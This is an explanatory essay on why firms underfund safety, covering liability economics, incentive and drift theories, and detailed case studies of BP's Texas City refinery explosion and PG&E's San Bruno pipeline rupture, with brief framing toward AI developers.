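# Do AI Developers Underfund Safety? Incentives, Detection and Legal Responses

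## What a safety budget is and why a firm might underfund it

A safety budget is the money, staff time and computing power that an organisation spends on preventing harm. It includes maintenance, testing, monitoring and legal compliance. At a refinery, it covers inspections, spare parts and the hours mechanics spend servicing machines before they fail. At a bank, it covers the staff who look for laundered money. At a developer of artificial intelligence (AI), it covers the researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour and the processors they use. Few organisations keep a single account for safety, so anyone who wants the total usually has to add up several.

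An organisation underfunds safety when it spends less on it than it would if it counted the harm to everyone, including outsiders. Lawyers and economists have studied this problem since at least the 1940s, mostly for ships, factories and power stations. Their reasoning also applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though competition between these companies adds further pressure to underspend.

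### When a precaution is worth its cost

No safety budget removes all risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells new recruits in its guide *ALARP "at a glance"* that only stopping an activity reduces its risk to zero, and that people will sometimes get hurt even where a firm has done all that the law requires. A firm therefore has to decide how much precaution is enough.

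The best-known test for how much precaution is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. The *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier in January 1944, ran against a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody called them because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody else was aboard to see the leak. To divide up the losses, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was at fault for leaving the barge unattended. He reasoned that this depends on the probability that a barge breaks away (P), the size of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of guarding against it (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

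Hand did not put numbers on any of this. He accepted that an attendant must sometimes go ashore, and he left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night. But the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and crews were constantly shifting barges, so he held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working day. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) defines the efficient level of care as the amount x that minimizes x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care and L is the loss if one happens. At that point, the last dollar spent on care reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Further spending on safety is wasteful because each extra dollar reduces the expected loss by less than a dollar.

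British law requires more of firms than a simple comparison of cost and risk. Since a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, a firm that wants to reject a practicable precaution has had to show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers £1 million plainly too much to spend to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. The law is vague about cases between these extremes, and HSE says in its advice on cost-benefit analysis that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors determine whether a cost is grossly disproportionate.

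Suppose a plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $2 billion of damage. A better maintenance programme would cost $10 million a year and cut the chance to 1%. That would reduce the expected damage by $20 million a year, twice the programme's cost, so Hand's test requires it. But if the firm owns only $500 million, that is the most it can lose, and the programme reduces its own expected loss by only $5 million a year. The firm therefore skips the programme, even though it has judged the risk correctly. The programme would pay for itself only if the firm stood to lose at least $1 billion.

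### Why a firm stops short

The missing $1.5 billion falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, a cost borne by someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. Even a rich firm never pays some of this cost, because victims cannot prove what made them ill, each lost too little to sue over, or the law gives them no claim. The standard example is a plant's neighbours, who don't buy from the firm or have a contract with it, and so cannot use a price or contract to demand more care.

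In other cases the law gives victims a claim, but the firm cannot pay it. This is the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm will treat the liability as if it were $30,000. The same logic applies to an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it ought not to, and may then spend too little on running it safely. In Shavell's model, where a firm is liable for every accident it causes, a firm with few enough assets takes no care at all. Above that level, care rises with the firm's assets.

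A firm's incentive to fund safety depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take due care, so the programme protects it completely from lawsuits as well as making an accident less likely. The table gives expected yearly costs for the $10 million example.

| Who bears the cost | Without the programme | With the programme |
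|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $40 million | $30 million |
| The firm, under strict liability | $10 million | $15 million |
| The firm, under a negligence rule | $10 million | $10 million |

With $500 million at stake, negligence law leaves the firm exactly indifferent between funding the maintenance programme and skipping it. Strict liability gives the firm a weaker incentive, which matches Shavell's general result that negligence gives sharper incentives to firms with limited assets. This calculation assumes that a court would always detect the missing maintenance afterwards. If there is any real chance that it would not, the firm skips the programme again.

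There is decent evidence that firms respond to this. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studied a US Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up after an insolvent subsidiary. Courts in some parts of the country already applied a narrow rule, so plants there served as a comparison group. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground, while output and employment did not measurably change. Work on the production process to prevent pollution fell by 15–17%. Both effects were concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts. The study concerns slow contamination, and the size of the effect may not carry over to sudden disasters. Still, this is close to a direct observation of firms cutting prevention once somebody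 else would bear the loss.

The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a similar but cruder result, that one extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This correlation may arise because dirtier businesses have more reason to add layers.

Managers respond to their own pay, though the discussion so far has treated the firm as a single decision-maker. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for results on a measurable task, the worker shifts attention to it from the rest. For example, a factory worker who is paid per piece makes more pieces but neglects the machine they are also supposed to maintain.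 The harder it is to measure maintenance, the smaller the bonus for output should be, and if maintenance can't be measured at all, a flat wage works best.

Prevention is among the hardest kinds of work to measure, because when it succeeds, nothing happens. Tying a bonus to accidents does not solve this, because accidents at any one site are so rare that the bonus would mostly reward luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to split the jobs, so that one person has strong incentives to produce and another, on steadier pay, looks after the equipment. Many firms have separate safety departments, which is consistent with this remedy, but it works only if the person on steadier pay can stop the equipment.

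The incentive to underfund safety is stronger because the savings come before the damage. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a "grace period" after a supervisor puts off maintenance. Output rises because the machines no longer stop for servicing, and maintenance spending falls, but the wear shows only later. In the example above, a plant manager who refuses the $10 million-a-year programme for five years saves $50 million and has about a 90% chance of leaving before any accident, compared with about 95% under the programme. No appraisal could tell those two managers apart by their accident records, but the one who refused would have much better accounts and would leave a neglected plant to a successor.

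Deferred maintenance, which is due but postponed, can also lead to more deferred maintenance. Repenning and Sterman traced this sequence in chemical plants after the cost cuts of the 1970s. When critical equipment breaks, someone has to fix it, so a manager with less money cuts planned work instead. Breakdowns rise, mechanics move to repairs from the planned work that would have prevented them, and breakdowns rise again. By now the plant is behind on its orders, and operators refuse to take running equipment out of service for a check. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

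A large budget can be a symptom of earlier neglect, so spending alone is an unreliable measure of safety. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont compared itself with the leaders of its industry and found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant, while its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. The money was going on overtime and rush orders for parts.

Returning to planned maintenance costs money before it saves any. When BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, did so in the mid-1990s, its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months. Later, the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58. These figures come from industry conference papers and a personal communication, so they may overstate the programme's success. A manager under orders to cut costs that year would have had to abandon the programme within the first six months.

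### Choice, drift and disagreement

A firm that weighs the costs and benefits of a safety programme and then skips it is underfunding safety deliberately, because its decision-makers know the risk. The capability trap usually isn't deliberate. Repenning and Sterman stress that it catches talented and dedicated managers, and they explain why these managers fail to notice. Suppose a manager puts pressure on workers and gets six extra hours of production per person each week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks, and four come from training and maintenance that workers have quietly dropped. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and increases the pressure.

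The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen generalised the point in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which pictures an organisation moving within three limits: bankruptcy, an intolerable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Managers push away from bankruptcy and staff push away from overwork, so the organisation drifts towards the limit of safe operation, where nothing pushes back until there is an accident. Backup protections hide this drift. When one of a plant's several independent safeguards lapses, nothing visible happens, so people conclude that the lapse was harmless.

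Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment had made the ship heavier. Passenger numbers and truck loads exceeded their limits, the berth did not suit the vessel, and the crew worked under time pressure with a changed docking procedure. People in different offices had made these decisions, generally to save a little time or money, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that if the final mistake had not sunk the ship, another would have.

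This account of how accidents build up is persuasive, but it is a weaker guide to responsibility, because somebody sets the pressure to save money. A target to cut fixed costs by a given percentage is a decision that someone made on a particular date, even if that person never thought about safeguards. Drift can also become a choice, when a warning reaches someone who has the power to spend and that person declines. The firm can then no longer excuse itself by saying that nobody could see the whole. The evidence that separates drift from choice therefore tends to be routine paperwork, such as an inspection report, a priced proposal or a reply.

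People can also disagree honestly about whether a safety budget is too small. The $10 million programme is worth its cost only if it lowers the yearly chance of an accident by at least half a percentage point. An engineer who expects a fall from 2% to 1% will call a refusal to fund it reckless. A colleague who expects a fall from 2% to 1.8% values the programme at $4 million and will call it a waste, and years of accident-free operation will not settle which of them is right. HSE normally avoids such arguments by relying on established good practice, but it recognises in its guidance that a new technology may have none. Firms and inspectors then have to compare risk and cost from first principles. Under-provision is hardest to prove in these cases, and self-serving optimism is also hardest to rule out, since the firm saves money by accepting the lower estimate of the programme's benefit.

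### What pushes the other way

Many firms spend more on safety than the law requires. HSE notes that some go beyond good practice because of an agreement with their staff, or because they want to be the best in their field. Staff have reason to push for safety because they are often the first people an accident would hurt. They also have leverage, because they can leave and they know which inspections never took place.

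Accidents and breakdowns also cost the firm itself money, so firms fund a good deal of safety out of self-interest, though less reliably than one might expect. At the Lima refinery, a team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop butane from being burned off, which saved $1.5 million a year and cut pollution. Team members had known about the problem and how to fix it for eight years.

Defenders of self-regulation cite reputation more often than any other force, but the evidence suggests that it protects investors better than people harmed by environmental violations. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies caught breaking US environmental law lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties, so little of the loss was reputational. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly,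 2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational loss on average. For firms that misstate their accounts, however, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found a reputational loss more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

The gap probably exists because reputation affects a firm through the people who deal with it. Investors, customers and suppliers ask for better terms after a firm lies to them, but people downwind of its chimney have no terms to change. This evidence suggests that customers will push strongly for safety when they are at risk themselves and can see the danger, as airline passengers sometimes can, but only weakly when the harm falls on strangers.

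Insurance could in principle solve the judgment-proof problem, since a fully insured firm pays for the whole expected loss through its premiums. But a firm with few assets to lose has little reason to buy cover. Someone with $30,000 who faces a possible $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else. Governments can make cover compulsory, as most US states do for drivers. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) concludes that compulsory cover tends to improve efforts to reduce risk when insurers can observe the care a firm takes, and to weaken them when insurers cannot. An insurer can easily check that a safety device is in place, but the quality of operators' training is much harder to check. A utility worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy might therefore train its operators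 less well than it would if its own money were at risk.

Four questions apply to any organisation that may have underfunded safety. First, how much did it spend, and on what, since a large total can hide neglected upkeep? Second, did it spend that amount because the harm would fall on others, because of how it paid its managers, because of drift, or because its people sincerely thought the risk was small? Third, how was the shortfall found, and could it have been found before the harm? Fourth, what did the law do about it? Shavell listed compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, parent-company liability, direct safety regulation and prosecution as legal remedies, and expected none of them to be enough alone. Regulators can only require what they know how to specify. The threat of prison can deter people who have too few assets to fear a damages claim, but it is costly for society.

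## BP's Texas City refinery: cost cuts before an explosion

The refinery at Texas City, near Houston, was BP's largest. On 23 March 2005 it exploded while workers were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Two bodies then examined BP's spending in unusual detail. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, drew on more than 30,000 documents and 370 interviews for *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP set up the second body, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), on the Safety Board's recommendation. Usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker, it studied how BP managed safety at all five of its American refineries.

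### How the tower overflowed

The unit included a 170-foot tower that separated light liquids from heavy ones. Operators pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out was closed. Their gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, and it wrongly showed the level falling. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound.

Liquid eventually spilled into a pipe at the top, and the pressure opened three relief valves lower down. The valves discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases, which had a tall stack open to the air. The drum filled, and liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud. An idling pickup truck probably ignited it.

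Many refineries send such releases to a flare, which burns the gas before it can collect, but this stack had no flare. All the dead were contractors working in or around office trailers, some of them only 121 feet from the drum. Most of the people killed or injured did not need to be near the unit during a startup.

### What the cuts removed

The cuts began under Amoco, the refinery's previous owner. Maintenance spending at Texas City fell 41% between 1992 and 1999, and capital spending fell 84% between 1992 and 2000. After BP and Amoco merged at the start of 1999, BP's chief executive told every business unit to cut its cash costs by at least 25% from their 1998 level by 2001. One refinery manager thought this was unsafe after the cuts of the 1990s and refused to make the full reduction. Texas City cut its fixed costs, which include pay, training and routine maintenance, by 23% in the first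 year. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by $33 million, or 45%.

Between 1998 and 2004, the training budget for BP's sites in the area, about 60% of which went to Texas City, fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and the training staff fell from 28 to eight. Computer lessons replaced much of the classroom teaching. The training department had asked since 2000 for simulators so that operators could practise handling emergencies, but it was refused, and its head later blamed the cost. Nobody had taught the operators on duty in March 2005 what could happen if they overfilled a tower.

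BP also merged two control-room jobs into one in 1999, then added a third unit to the same operator's duties. BP estimated that running all three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal conditions. An internal review in 2001 called for a second operator at every planned startup, but managers did not apply this to the section that exploded. On the day of the explosion, the operator at the controls was alone and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

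The history of the stack is the clearest example of a safety decision being made on cost. Amoco's standards required the company to replace such stacks when it made major changes to them, yet in 1997 it replaced this drum and stack with similar equipment. It had already rejected a $400 million project that would have removed all such stacks from the refinery. In 2002, engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve this unit too. A narrower pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery manager told them to "bank the savings". The $150,000 was the saving on the pipe alone, so a full connection would have cost more.

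The link between money and the broken instruments is weaker. Managers knew before the startup that the level gauge was faulty and did not have it repaired, but technicians also worked from out-of-date data sheets, which would have cost little to correct. The Baker Panel observed that the refineries with the most reliable equipment are often not the ones that spend the most on maintenance.

By 2004, Texas City was spending more on maintenance than comparable refineries. Its maintenance spending had risen 33% over 2003 and 2004, largely because of breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. This fits the spiral of deferred maintenance described earlier. Managers took the comparison with other refineries as a sign of inefficiency and set a goal of cutting maintenance by 25%.

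In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut, this time to the 2005 capital budget. The refinery's leader objected that the cut was too deep and got less than half of it restored. The explosion came less than three months into the budget year, so this cut could have done little to cause it. It matters more as evidence that executives were willing to keep cutting after several years of warnings.

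### A reassuring injury rate

BP judged safety at its refineries mainly by the recordable injury rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. At Texas City the rate was about a third of the industry average. In July 2004 the refinery reported its lowest rate ever to BP's head of refining, although a fire had done $30 million of damage that March and a contractor had fallen to his death in May.

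The rate mostly counts common accidents such as slips and falls. Explosions are so rare that a plant can go years without one while its equipment decays, and a leak that doesn't ignite isn't counted. The drum and stack had eight serious releases between 1994 and 2004, two of which caught fire. Other available figures did reflect this danger. Leaks and spills at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and the share of safety repairs and other corrective actions closed on time fell from 95% to 79%. The manager responsible for preventing explosions and major leaks noted that this share had fallen since BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses in 2003.

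Under the bonus scheme that remained, cost made up 50% of the score and safety 10%, and the only safety measure was the injury rate. This is close to the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled, except that BP measured some of the neglected work and chose not to base bonuses on it. Executives raised the site's bonus scores after a year in which three people died there. They had considered stepping in at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate was improving.

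BP had reason to know that injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a major accident, because that was one of the main lessons of a 2003 report by British investigators on accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. The Baker Panel found that BP was not alone in relying on injury rates. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, also used them to choose many of its inspection targets, and it had made only one planned inspection of Texas City's defences against explosions, in 1998.

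### The warnings and what became of them

In 2002 a new director found the refinery "in complete decline" and commissioned a study. The team counted more than 80 releases of flammable or other hydrocarbon material in two years, warned of a major accident and recommended spending an extra $235 million on maintenance. Executives in London received this study. A second team, asked to explain the refinery's condition, traced it to the spending cuts of the previous decade. In October 2002 the head of refining declared a financial "crisis mode", and the manager of the part of the refinery that later exploded stopped new training courses, but said that safety should not suffer.

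Managers responded to the study by proposing a five-year, $150 million programme, but it went mostly to docks, tanks and pipes outside the processing units rather than to the units themselves, where the later accidents happened. In 2003 BP's auditors said the refinery's assets were in poor condition and criticised a "checkbook mentality", meaning that managers spent whatever money they had instead of asking for enough to deal with the risks. A separate review that year found that most proposed fixes for equipment failures had stalled for lack of money.

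The last large warning came from the Telos Group, consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 in late 2004. They reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said people saw production and budgets rewarded before anything else. The refinery's leader accepted the findings. In February 2005 his team presented them to two senior refining executives and asked for $41 million of the cuts to be restored in the following year's budget. On 15 March the site's safety plan listed as a key risk that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the leader told supervisors that the refinery had made more than $1 billion in 2004, its best profit ever.

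### Did BP underfund safety deliberately?

The Baker Panel said it had too little evidence to decide whether BP had ever "intentionally withheld resources" from safety to save money, but BP took this as vindication. The panel's terms of reference excluded assigning blame. It had no access to the refineries' detailed budget requests, and most of the plant managers from 2000 to 2004 had left. It did conclude that BP had not always provided the resources that strong safety performance required.

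BP staff told the panel that requests for legal compliance and long-term upkeep usually received full funding, and that commercial projects absorbed most of the cuts. The Safety Board's evidence is hard to reconcile with this. In the first budget papers for 2005, the 25% cut also covered spending on compliance and safe operation, and executives refused much of what the refinery's leader asked them to restore. The panel had been unable to look for refusals of this kind.

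In its defence, BP could cite its own investigators, who found no evidence that anyone had "consciously or intentionally" put others at risk, according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*. A BP spokesman quoted in EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* said they had not identified budget decisions as a root cause. Spending on BP's American refineries had also risen every year from 2002. BP's chief executive, John Browne, later described a gradual drift, telling staff that the business had "made do" for so long that it stopped noticing what it lacked.

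That account fits 1999 reasonably well, but late 2004 much less well. In 1999, executives ordered the same percentage cut at every refinery without asking what each could spare. That was careless, but little suggests that they knew what it would do at Texas City. By late 2004, BP's own studies had tied the refinery's condition to earlier cuts, three people had died there that year, and its manager had said the new cut went too far. Executives may have been misled by the injury rate, and no document shows anyone weighing the risk of an explosion against the savings. But they knew in general terms that the refinery was dangerous and short of money, and they still cut its budget. By the definition used here, that was deliberate underfunding, even if nobody intended or foresaw this particular accident.

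### Fines, the guilty plea and the settlements

In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA collected $77,860 in penalties from the refinery, not counting a case still open over two deaths in 2004. Six months after the explosion, OSHA fined BP about $21 million for more than 300 "willful" violations, the largest penalty in the agency's history at the time. In law, "willful" covers plain indifference to the rules as well as deliberate wrongdoing. BP agreed to correct the hazards.

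Two more workers died in accidents at the refinery in 2008. When inspectors returned in 2009, they found 270 failures to fix earlier problems and 439 new willful violations. OSHA proposed fines of $56.7 million for the failures and $30.7 million for the new violations, according to Claims Journal's *BP Refinery in Texas Hit with Record $87 Million Fine* (2009). BP's refinery manager replied that its safety efforts were among the most strenuous the industry had seen.

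OSHA reached these sums by charging BP for 270 uncorrected problems over 30 days each, where the law allowed up to $7,000 a day per problem, and for 439 willful violations at about the legal maximum of $70,000 each. Neither sum depended on how much BP had saved or how much harm it had caused. OSHA (2010) later explained that it had counted 29 problems twice, which reduced the first sum to $50.6 million. BP paid that in full and, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BP to Pay $50.6 Million Fine for Failures at Refinery* (2010), promised to spend at least $500 million on safety at the refinery. It contested the new violations and in 2012 agreed to pay another $13 million, according to OSHA's *BP Texas City Violations and Settlement Agreements*.

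BP's American refining subsidiary also agreed in 2007 to plead guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act and pay a $50 million criminal fine, and a federal judge accepted the plea in 2009. BP set aside at least $1.6 billion for civil claims by injured workers and bereaved families.

| Item | Sum |
|---|---|
| OSHA penalties collected in the 20 years before the explosion | $77,860 |
| Saving from the narrower flare pipe, 2002 | $150,000 |
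| Fall in the area's yearly training budget, 1998–2004 | $1.4 million |
| OSHA penalty, 2005 | about $21 million |
| Cut in capital spending on safety and compliance, 1998–99 | $33 million |
| Criminal fine | $50 million |
| OSHA penalties, 2010 and 2012 | $63.6 million |
| Refinery's profit, 2004 | over $1 billion |
| Set aside for civil claims | at least $1.6 billion |

The record penalty of 2005 was smaller than the cut in safety-related capital spending in 1999 alone. All the OSHA penalties and the criminal fine total about $135 million, or roughly seven weeks of the refinery's 2004 profit. A firm that expected to pay only the fines might well have judged the cuts worth making.

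The calculation changes when civil claims are included. An extra $33 million a year on safety pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1.6 billion loss by about two percentage points. That is a large reduction, but a plausible one at a refinery where a single stack had eight serious releases in about a decade. BP's later budgets suggest that it came to see the old ones as too small. It planned to raise spending on maintenance, inspections and training at its five American refineries from $1.2 billion in 2005 to an average of $1.7 billion a year from 2007 to 2010, though some of the increase may have been a reaction to public scrutiny.

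BP could pay for the harm, so the judgment-proof problem does not explain its choices. But the people who set the budgets had different incentives than the company did. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the panel's review, five of them from 2001 to 2003. The Telos consultants reported that managers found it more acceptable to cut spending on equipment than on personal safety, because injuries counted against them immediately, while an equipment failure might come "on someone else's watch".

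## PG&E's gas pipelines: safety money collected and not spent

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) is California's largest utility. A state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides in advance how much the company may collect from its customers. After one of PG&E's gas pipelines exploded in 2010, auditors could therefore check whether the company had spent the money its customers had paid for upkeep. Investigators at Texas City had to work out what the refinery needed, because no outsider had approved the budgets that BP cut.

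### How a utility can profit from postponed work

Most customers of a gas utility cannot switch to a rival, so a regulator sets its prices. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, PG&E files a general rate case every three years. Other parties contest any spending they think unreasonable or unnecessary, and the commission decides which programmes to approve and how much to allow for them. PG&E's gas transmission system, made up of large high-pressure pipelines, had separate rate cases. The approved revenue covers the forecast cost of running the system plus a set rate of profit on what shareholders have invested in it. If the company spends less than forecast, it generally keeps the difference until the next case.

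The rule is meant to reward efficiency, but it rewards neglect at least as much. Suppose the regulator allows $10 million a year for three years to inspect pipes. One company finds a cheaper contractor, inspects every pipe for $6 million a year and keeps $12 million over the three years. At the next rate case, the regulator cuts its allowance to $6 million a year to match the lower cost. A second company also spends $6 million a year, but inspects only 60% of its pipes. It keeps $12 million too, and can then ask for the full $10 million a year again, plus $12 million to clear the backlog.

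If the regulator agrees, the second company's customers pay $72 million over six years for $60 million of inspections, while the first company's customers pay $48 million. For the first three years the two companies' accounts look identical, so a regulator who reads only the accounts cannot tell which one has left pipes unchecked.

### The San Bruno explosion

On the evening of 9 September 2010, a 30-inch PG&E transmission pipeline burst under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The blast left a crater 72 feet long and threw a 3,000-pound section of pipe about 100 feet. Eight people died, 58 were injured and 38 homes burned down. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas, partly because its staff did not know who had authority to close the valves. According to the commission's safety staff, a mechanic worked out which valves to shut from television news and his own knowledge of the system.

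The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates pipeline accidents, traced the rupture to a partly welded seam in a short length of pipe that PG&E had laid in 1956 (*Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire*, 2011). The defect would have been visible when the pipe was laid. On the day of the accident, poorly planned electrical work at a terminal in Milpitas let the pressure rise, and the seam gave way.

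The NTSB also blamed PG&E's integrity management programme, which was meant to find weak pipes before they failed. A later NTSB letter described two government failures that contributed to the explosion. State and federal regulators had exempted older pipelines from pressure tests that would probably have exposed the defect, and the state commission had not noticed that PG&E's programme was inadequate. Inspectors had audited the programme before the explosion and found no violations, but they read procedures and records and did not dig up pipes.

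PG&E accepted responsibility for the bad pipe but argued that, once it was in the ground, nothing a reasonable operator would have done could have prevented the accident. The Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), the arm of the commission that argues for customers, replied that PG&E now admitted that an inspection from inside the pipe would have revealed the defect. PG&E had used a cheaper inspection method instead.

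### What the auditors could prove

The commission's safety division hired Overland Consulting, a specialist in utility accounts, to compare PG&E's gas transmission spending from 1997 to 2010 with the approved amounts. PG&E commissioned its own analysis, which, according to Brattle's *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, concluded that the company had spent at least as much as its approved revenue allowed for. Overland's project manager accepted several of the criticisms that PG&E's expert, Matthew O'Loughlin, made of the audit. The table compares the revised figures in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (Harpster, 2012) with O'Loughlin's.

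| Comparison | Overland | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, 1997–2010 | $40 million below approved | $19 million above |
| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | $117 million below approved | $262 million above |
| Revenue above the approved level, 1999–2010 | $244 million | $516 million |
| Revenue beyond what the authorised profit required, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $480 million |

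Both sides agreed that the business was very profitable. It earned an average return of more than 14% a year on shareholders' money, when the commission had authorised a little over 11%. O'Loughlin attributed much of the surplus to gas storage rather than pipelines. Harpster thought this distinction largely pointless, because storage relied heavily on the pipelines and the same customers paid for both.

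Overland and O'Loughlin disagreed about spending mainly because there was no approved figure for any year but one. The commission had usually accepted a settlement between PG&E and the other parties instead of ruling on each cost, so both experts had to infer the budget from the settlement. For capital spending from 2008 to 2010, Overland estimated a budget of about $662 million, while O'Loughlin's figures imply about $335 million. PG&E spent $610 million, which was 8% less than Overland's estimate and 82% more than O'Loughlin's. They disagreed about maintenance partly because O'Loughlin had counted as ordinary upkeep $22 million that PG&E spent responding to the explosion.

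The administrative law judge who heard the case refused to choose between the two experts. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Regarding Alleged Violations* (2015), he made no finding on whether PG&E had underspent in those 13 years, except in 2004, when the commission had ruled on a contested case and stated its figures. The experts largely agreed that PG&E had spent about $70 million less than approved that year. Most of the gap was in capital spending, where Overland counted $81 million spent out of $142 million approved.

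That one year makes up more than 40% of the total shortfall Overland found. It is also the best evidence here that underspending is easy to prove when there is an approved figure to compare it with. Nobody examining an AI developer has such a figure. Even for PG&E the proof was incomplete, because the maintenance accounts did not separate safety work from other work.

Newspapers made stronger claims. Nalder (2012), in *PG&E Diverted Safety Money for Profits, Bonuses*, reported that PG&E had diverted more than $100 million over 15 years to uses including shareholders' profits and executives' bonuses. The commission's president, Michael Picker, told state senators much the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds for safety went to utility execs' pay instead, PUC president says* (2015).

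Overland said PG&E used its surplus for "general corporate purposes". PG&E paid bonuses and dividends in those years, but it pooled unspent maintenance money with its other income, so nobody can trace a particular dollar from pipeline maintenance to a bonus. Overland later audited PG&E's smaller distribution lines and again could not say exactly how the company had spent the money (Claims Journal, 2013).

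### What the engineers asked for

PG&E's own budget papers provided better evidence. They recorded what the transmission staff had requested and what managers then approved, and PG&E's expert did not contest the conclusions Overland drew from them. The table combines these figures, compiled by the Division of Ratepayer Advocates, with Harpster's estimate of each year's surplus.

| Year | Requested for maintenance and pipe inspection | Approved by managers | Revenue beyond what the authorised profit required |
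|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $91.1 million | $67.8 million | $43.5 million |
| 2009 | $86.7 million | $71.4 million | $39.2 million |
| 2010 | $81.8 million | $64.8 million | $26.8 million |

In 2007, PG&E staff wrote that the inspection programme needed at least $18 million the next year to meet a 2012 federal deadline, and $22 million to stay on schedule. Managers approved $16.4 million and later withdrew $1 million of that. Staff also warned that postponing maintenance does the most harm when it continues for several years, and predicted that this would probably happen from 2008 to 2010. Van Derbeken (2013), in *PG&E engineers warned of spending cuts*, reported that engineers told executives they might be endangering the public.

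PG&E saved money partly by changing how it inspected its pipes. The thorough method sends an instrument through the inside of the pipe. The cheaper one checks for signs of corrosion from outside, and the judge held that it could not detect a bad seam. In its own papers, PG&E called the cheaper method "a much less thorough evaluation" and recorded that engineers strongly preferred internal inspection for high-stress pipes but could not afford it. Internal inspections fell from 54% of the miles PG&E assessed in 2005–2008 to 13% in 2009 and 2010. PG&E knew that neighbouring Southern California Gas planned to inspect about six times as much high-risk pipeline internally.

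PG&E had also replaced little of its old pipe. Until 2000 it had committed to replacing 15 miles of transmission line a year, which would have meant 165 miles by the end of 2010. It then switched to choosing pipes by risk, which it expected would save $60 million, and it replaced only about 25 miles. Choosing by risk can be sensible, since age alone is a crude guide to which pipes will fail. But Overland found that PG&E had stopped setting goals for the programme or tracking its projects, and that after 2004 the programme existed in name only.

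The cuts of 2008–2010 may not have caused the explosion. In 2004, PG&E already planned internal inspections for only 328 of the 975 miles that federal rules required it to assess, so it might not have inspected the San Bruno pipe internally even with a full budget in 2008. The earlier decision to rely on the cheaper method is more closely connected to the accident.

### Freedom to move money

PG&E's president conceded in a public statement that past practices in its gas business "were not what they should have been" (PG&E, 2012). At the hearings, O'Loughlin offered a narrower defence, that how much a settlement provides is a separate question from how much a utility ought to spend. If a settlement provided $50 million, he said, it might have made sense to spend more or less.

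A utility has good reason to depart from its budget, because nobody can know three years ahead which pipes will leak, and following the budget line by line would waste money on the wrong ones. In October 2009, for instance, PG&E suspended corrosion work for the rest of the year so that crews could repair the many leaks that new surveys had found. Even the Division of Ratepayer Advocates accepted that "how PG&E spends its money is up to PG&E".

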